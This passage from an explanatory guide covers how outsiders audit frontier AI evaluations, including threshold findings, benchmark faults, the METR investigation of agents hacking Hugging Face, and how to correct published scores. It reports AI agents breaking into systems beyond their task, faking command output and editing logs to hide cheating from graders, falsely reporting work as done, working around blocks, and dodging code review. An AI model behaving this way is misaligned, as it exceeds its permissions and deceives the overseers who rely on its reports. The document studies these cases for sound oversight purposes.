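| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Public summary with results | Disclosure of any involvement | No, a summary |
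| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Summary on California's model | As in California | No, a summary |

The developer in the invented example could probably meet California's requirement for a test summary with one paragraph. It would have to state that the developer tested for hacking ability, that the tests didn't rule out the model reaching the threshold, and that no outsider took part. It would have to mention the 35 disputed attempts only if leaving them out made the statement misleading.

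### Uplift without crossing the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much judgement can be needed to get from results to a finding. The two products use the same weights, but Fable 5 is on general sale with extra filters, while vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some of the filters lifted. The company believes Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet finds it doesn't cross CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

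These two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without being able to replace such a specialist.

The strongest evidence for crossing came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Three generalist biologists and three plant pathology specialists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

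Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The sample is very small, however. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take both top places one time in five, so the ranking is compatible with several explanations. The card also describes no teams without the model, so readers can't tell whether the specialists would have won without it.

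Other tests had better comparisons. For one that involved predicting and designing RNA sequences, the company had results from 57 skilled people. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts was above the 90th percentile of their results for prediction and above the 75th for design. The data were unpublished, so they are unlikely to have leaked into the training data, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

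However, expert testers found that the model rarely produced ideas they considered new, and that it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams designed catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. It also gave less weight to high scores because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. That may well be true in biology, but the company has seen it mainly in software.

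An outsider can check that the finding follows from the definition and compare the reported scores with the human baselines. The company decides, without a published rule, how far poor judgement outweighs a good result in the plant exercise. Anthropic treats a model as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, unless compelling evidence shows that it hasn't. It didn't apply the same default to CB-2, although it calls the model "near the border".

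The threshold had also changed recently. In March 2025 Anthropic added one to the policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel weapons again on 26 May, two weeks before the card came out. It says the May revision tracks the threat better. Anyone can check the dates in the published changelog, but not whether the company had this model's results in mind. The June finding would have been harder to defend under the 2025 wording.

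Despite this finding, Anthropic added classifiers that restrict frontier biology research in Fable 5 and planned a vetted-access programme for Mythos 5's biological abilities. If the model had crossed CB-2, the policy would have recommended that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that recommendation on its own. According to the card, a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

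### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

According to the same card, Mythos 5 doesn't cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains the doubling.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing normally make AI systems nine times as powerful in a year, doubling the pace would make them 9 × 9 = 81 times as powerful. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also specified that the overall pace has to rise. If progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year but AI tools brought it back to nine, the tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the model wouldn't have crossed the threshold.

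The main evidence on whether the model could replace staff is the company's experience of using it. The card supports this with examples from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review.

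These examples are more useful to a sceptical reader than another benchmark score, but a model could make all these mistakes and still do most of the work. Claude itself identified the problems, and the card gives no comparable count for human engineers.

Anthropic uses its own index of capabilities to measure the pace of progress. Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scores 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8). The company sees a similar departure from the earlier trend for both models, and therefore no further acceleration. The intervals are so wide that the difference between the two models could be close to zero or several points, so the index is weak evidence about a small change in pace.

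Anthropic also relies on unpublished internal measures of acceleration. It no longer relies on its automated research tests, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. Outsiders have only the index, the examples and METR's external testing, which Anthropic describes as consistent with its own finding.

METR was more critical of an earlier argument. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considers the February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. The reviewers had access to non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but readers of the public report alone had even less evidence than the reviewers.

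Mistakes in such judgements can spread to later documents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Relying on the earlier assessment saves work and is sensible if that assessment was right. Within weeks, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The policy attaches no probability to either term, so readers can tell the direction of the change but not its size.

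### Astra and the Critical threshold

Early in August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model at the Critical level. OpenAI then released the model but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

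The definition has no numerical limit, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones are "hardened". Faced with this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, as the invented developer did after its larger run. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger when doing so delays its product, although the label may impress some customers. The UK AI Security Institute's tests give outsiders independent evidence of Astra's hacking ability, but they don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

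It is harder to check whether OpenAI then did what its framework required. The 2025 version requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they met a tougher security standard. The Next Web adds that a new monitoring system, which increases computing needs by about 20%, became mandatory for the most capable training runs.

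These steps are burdensome, but OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it decided how to apply it. Outsiders can verify that the company announced the measures and later released the model, but they can't inspect the paused workloads or the standard those workloads had to meet.

### Independent scorings

Several groups have scored developers' transparency or frameworks since 2025, and the scores are generally low. The groups' methods differ too much for their scores to be compared. The Audit Cards study of 20 evaluation reports comes closest to scoring risk reports themselves.

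In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap with practices already in use. The criteria come from fields where engineers understand failures better, which may make the standard too strict for AI. The scores measure what companies promise, so a company could score well and then break its promises.

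The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data, model evaluations and effects on users. In 2025 the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and in which companies were included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A model's risk report affects only some of the indicators, so IBM's high score isn't evidence that it assesses catastrophic risks better than Anthropic does.

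The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. This allows more judgement than a checklist but is harder to repeat. In July 2025 the panel graded seven companies using 33 indicators. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of systems smarter than people.

METR's review is probably more useful than a checklist score to someone deciding whether to believe a particular claim, even though it gives no score, because the reviewers examined one argument with access to evidence the public couldn't see. A checklist scorer would probably have given the same report credit for publishing its reasoning.

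### Why developers publish so little detail

The risks of misuse and of leakage into training data justify withholding some details of the biological tests. Time also limits what a report can include. In July 2026, Anthropic changed the reporting period for its Risk Reports, partly because it found it hard to cover very recent developments at short notice.

Anthropic gives a further reason in the Mythos 5 card. Once it has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may publish less detail on whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer then matters less to the level of risk. That makes sense if the safeguards work, but readers then need more evidence about them. The eleven-month classifier gap shows that a company can be mistaken about its own safeguards.

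In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the governance institute GovAI welcome the Risk Reports for increasing transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Under its policy, Anthropic must show its unpublished measures of research speed to an outside reviewer only once a model has crossed the threshold those measures help assess, unless the Trust asks for a review.

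## Auditing a published evaluation and correcting it

Developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to repeat a test, but they often publish enough for some checks. An auditor should start with the checks that take minutes, because a failure there can make the slower ones pointless. For example, if the number of attempts on the card doesn't match the number in the data, there is no reason to spend a week reading transcripts.

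### An order of work

The table lists the checks roughly in order of increasing effort. The risk statement is quick to read but comes last because judging it requires the results of the other checks.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What failure looks like | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the claim be false? | The card | "Strong safety results", with no number or decision rule | There is nothing to audit yet. Ask for a specific claim. |
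| Do the counts add up? | The card and the flow count | 500 attempts planned, 485 analysed, 15 unexplained | Don't rely on the score until the developer accounts for the gap. |
| Does the manifest match the card? | The manifest | "No internet" on the card, open network in the manifest | The score may be right, but for other conditions than the card describes. |
| Does the code reproduce the number? | The rows for each attempt and the code | The script counts 203 solutions, not 205 | Someone made a mistake or edited a file by hand. Find the rows that differ. |
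| Do the transcripts bear out the grades? | A random sample of transcripts | A pass that used a leaked answer | Estimate the fault rate, then search every transcript for the same fault. |
| Do the tasks have correct answers? | Task files, reference solutions, an expert | The reference solution fails | Failures on that task say nothing about the model. Recompute without it. |
| Does the risk statement go beyond the evidence? | The risk summary and all the results above | "Safe to sell", with no test of the safeguards | The score may stand, but the claim doesn't. |

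In the invented evaluation, one person could get from the card to the code within a day. The developer claims that the upper end of the interval is below 50%, a claim that could turn out to be false. The four groups of attempts in the flow count add up to 500, the limits on the card match the manifest, and the script prints 41.0%. These checks don't test the grader, so the auditor still has to read transcripts and test the tasks.

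To audit the risk statement, Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes starting from the exact claim, then looking for the system it covers, the threat, the threshold, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The auditor rates the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories and combines the ratings into a weighted score out of 100. A separate label records confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low, because a company can explain its reasoning clearly while redacting all the evidence behind it.

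The total score can hide a serious gap. Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weight, 18 points, but a document with no points there and full marks elsewhere would still score 82. An auditor judging a release should probably report the eight ratings separately.

### How many transcripts to read

If a share *p* of all transcripts contains a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the rule of three used earlier to check the grader. With 60 clean transcripts, the true fault rate may still be 3/60, or 5%. With 30 it may be 10%, and with 300 it may be 1%.

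In the invented evaluation, 5% of the 500 attempts is 25, enough to move the score by five percentage points, but only 11 more legitimate solutions would reverse the conclusion.

It also matters which transcripts the auditor draws from. A random 60 of all 500 would have about an 86% chance of including at least one of the 15 false passes. A random 60 of the 220 attempts that the grader passed would have a chance of over 99%. But a sample of passes can't contain a wrongly failed solution, so the auditor needs a separate sample of failures. The developer's clean sample of 60 ordinary failures leaves room for about 13 missed solutions among the 260, slightly more than the conclusion can bear. Reading 100 would reduce this to about eight. (The rule is a little pessimistic here, because the sample is a large part of the whole.)

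An auditor can therefore set a minimum sample size by working out how many faults would reverse the conclusion, converting that number to a rate, and dividing three by the rate. The auditor should choose the transcripts at random after the developer has published their hashes. If the sample contains faults, the uncertainty is larger. Three faults in 60 transcripts give an estimated rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%.

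None of this arithmetic helps with faults that readers can't recognise. For example, a reader who doesn't know that a task is impossible will read a failed attempt and agree with the failing grade.

### Benchmarks with faulty tasks

In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found large numbers of faulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real software bug, and a model passes if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

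Some of the tests check for details that the task description doesn't mention. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. That is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

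The audit relied on stored attempts, the tests and the original fixes. Reasoning text also revealed a different problem, which was that models had memorized information about some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them it recalled release notes describing the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description.

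OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, model attempts and tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents with access to each task's code, followed by a researcher's judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). They formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, so their result is at least partly independent of it.

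Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they can't show how many faults the filter missed among the other 445. Reading a random 60 of those would have helped estimate the number. The best score on the benchmark, 80.3%, corresponds to 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the lower count, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the same count. In the remaining cases, the model may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solution during training.

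FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a revision on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The counts in the changelog match this figure. Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in the hardest tier, and removed five from the main set and seven from the hardest tier, so 147 problems were affected. After the removals 338 problems were left, so the original set must have had 350, and 147/350 is 42%.

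Outsiders couldn't have done most of this audit, since only 12 problems are public. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose after the correction but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore mattered little to people who had used the benchmark to choose between models, but anyone who had compared a score with a fixed capability threshold would have underestimated the models.

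### The Hugging Face investigation

The hardest audit of the year concerned ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published 91 pages on the same day.

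METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually clear about what its three investigators could see during six days at OpenAI.

| Subject | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text | Small parts of many transcripts, exact times for most actions |
| Agents' messages | Over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | A small share sent by other routes |
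| Main model | Records of its behaviour | Any way to run it again |
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI's response | Conversations with nine researchers about the agents and the data | Direct access to its infrastructure, its report before publication |

The investigators almost worked from a badly incomplete set of transcripts. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their writers in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the writers of roughly 30% of such messages were in the set. It then supplied a much larger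 set, selected by whether an agent had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, well over 95% of the relevant ones came from agents in that set.

Other auditors can use this method if they have two records of the same events. In the invented evaluation, the practice servers keep their own logs, and every break-in logged there should also appear in a transcript.

A few people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR didn't catch Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a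 useful check.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In more than 7% of them, agents had faked the output of a command to hide their cheating from a grader. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. Agents also edited logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a separate logging system. A harness should therefore write its transcripts somewhere the agent can't reach.

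The scores from these runs would have been almost worthless. Within hours, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, so they could have submitted correct answers without exploiting anything. They held back because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the grader to check how they got the string. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. An auditor could easily have found the omission by comparing the grader in the manifest with the one in the paper, but recomputing the scores would only have confirmed them.

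Checking the tasks might have prevented some of the damage. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

OpenAI's report covers some of what the outside investigators couldn't examine. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a software server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, when both companies found the same stolen credentials and outside account in their records. Because METR didn't check OpenAI's report, agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

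OpenAI also set the dates and could redact non-public information. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* object that a report on these terms isn't independent. The objection has some merit, and METR admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls when drafting the report. But METR also states that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report's account of the agents' behaviour in that week seems well supported, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI responded adequately, which was outside its scope.

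### Correcting a published result

Suppose an auditor of the invented evaluation runs the reference solutions for the 29 tasks that the model never solved. Five of the solutions fail because someone had installed a repaired version of the program on the practice server, which made those tasks impossible. Without them, the score is 205/475, or 43.2%, the interval runs from 36.2% to 50.1%, and the test no longer rules out the threshold.

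The developer should publish a new version of the card and keep the old one available. An invented entry at the top could read: "Version 2, 20 October 2026. An outside auditor found that five of the 100 tasks had no working solution. Without them, the score is 43.2%, not 41.0%. The threshold is no longer ruled out." The plan had no rule for impossible tasks, so the deviation log also needs an entry stating that the developer already knew the results when it removed the tasks.

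The run manifest and transcripts should stay as they are, because they remain an accurate record of what happened. Batzner and colleagues do this in Every Eval Ever, where nobody can change a record once the database has accepted it. Contributors add explicit corrections and retractions instead, so anyone repeating an old analysis can still find its data. The old file can't be edited to link to the correction, so that link has to be stored elsewhere, for example in an index that software reads before using any record. Otherwise, new comparisons will keep using the wrong score.

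Conflicting results don't always require a correction. The database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores as valid records. Similarly, METR's modelling fix changed its time horizons without invalidating any of the original attempts.

The developer should correct a score if the records still support a result, and retract it if they don't. For example, if the grader was faulty and the transcripts are lost, nobody can work out the right number. The retraction should give the run's identifier and the reason, and the page should stay online so that old links lead to the retraction.

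People who relied on the number also need to hear about the change. Staufer and colleagues ask for contact details and a way to submit corrections, which helps people report errors to the evaluator but doesn't notify those who used the old result. The developer should keep a list of the officials, reviewers, customers and databases that received the card, and post a public notice for everyone else.

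A notice of errors can be published before the corrected scores are ready. On 11 May, a month before its revision, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow after human review. Readers could immediately stop relying on small score differences. An early notice may get details wrong, as this one probably did, but that does less harm than telling readers nothing for a month.

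### When a correction reopens a release decision

The size of a correction is a poor guide to whether it matters for release. A change of 2.2 points reverses the finding on the invented card, but a ten-point change to a test that nobody used for the release decision would not matter. The developer should reopen the decision if the correction changes the outcome of a rule the decision relied on, or removes the only evidence for a claim in the risk summary.

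In the invented example, the correction doesn't require a new decision. The summary already treats the threshold as not ruled out, because of the run with the larger budget, and recommends the protective measures. The developer has to correct the row for the planned test and ask the evaluator who signed the disagreement to reconsider it, since it relied on that test. If the head of risk had accepted the evaluator's view and approved the sale, the correction would have removed the basis for the approval.

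The same fault may affect other runs. The developer can use the hash of the task files in each manifest to find every run that used the five broken tasks, including the one with the larger budget. If two of the broken tasks were among that run's 40, removing them would raise its score from 55% to 110/190, or 58%.

When a model is already on sale, the developer may have to act before it has the final numbers. It could suspend access to the affected abilities while it repeats the analysis, then restore access if the original finding holds. OpenAI similarly acted well before it had finished investigating the Hugging Face attack. It blocked ExploitGym and removed it from its list of evaluations on 20 July, and had shut down all workloads using the main model's family by 23 July.

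Corrections can also make a model look less dangerous, and a developer has more reason to search for these. If the developer audits only the results that would delay a release, it will mostly find errors that make the delay seem unnecessary. It can avoid this by deciding before each run how many transcripts and tasks to audit, and auditing that many whatever the score.
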